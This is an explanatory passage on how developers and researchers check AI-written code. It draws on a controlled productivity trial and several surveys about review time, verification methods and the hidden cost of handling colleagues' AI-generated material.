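Checking is easier to observe in coding because researchers can record developers' screens. The evaluator METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a controlled trial that randomly decided, for most tasks, whether a developer could use AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects, according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). They believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

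*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists some possible reasons for the extra time. Developers accepted less than 44% of AI-generated code and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. On the 71-minute task, this cleanup would take about six minutes, more than half of the extra time.

The trial used tools from early 2025, and developers worked with them step by step. Today's agents can finish much longer tasks by themselves, so the 19% figure doesn't reflect current productivity. The difference between the developers' impressions and their measured times is still a good reason to be careful with surveys, which are the main source on more recent tools.

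*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second survey 82% reported spending less time writing code. On average, developers reported spending less time on all six tasks in the survey except reviewing. One developer reported spending more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

Reading every line of AI-written code may no longer be practical. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Some reviewers seem to be changing their methods. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took, and running or exploring the code ranked about one place higher when AI had written it. Running code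 is a better test than reading it if the reviewer tries difficult cases. But many people check very little, and a program that runs without errors can still calculate the wrong average. When scientists described how they verify AI-written code in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% mentioned running it to see whether it produced errors, 19.4% mentioned reading it, and 2.8% mentioned using a set of tests.

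People who never used the tool also do some of the checking. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of the 299 people who answered had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's question about time saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so these hours were not subtracted from the savings their colleagues reported.
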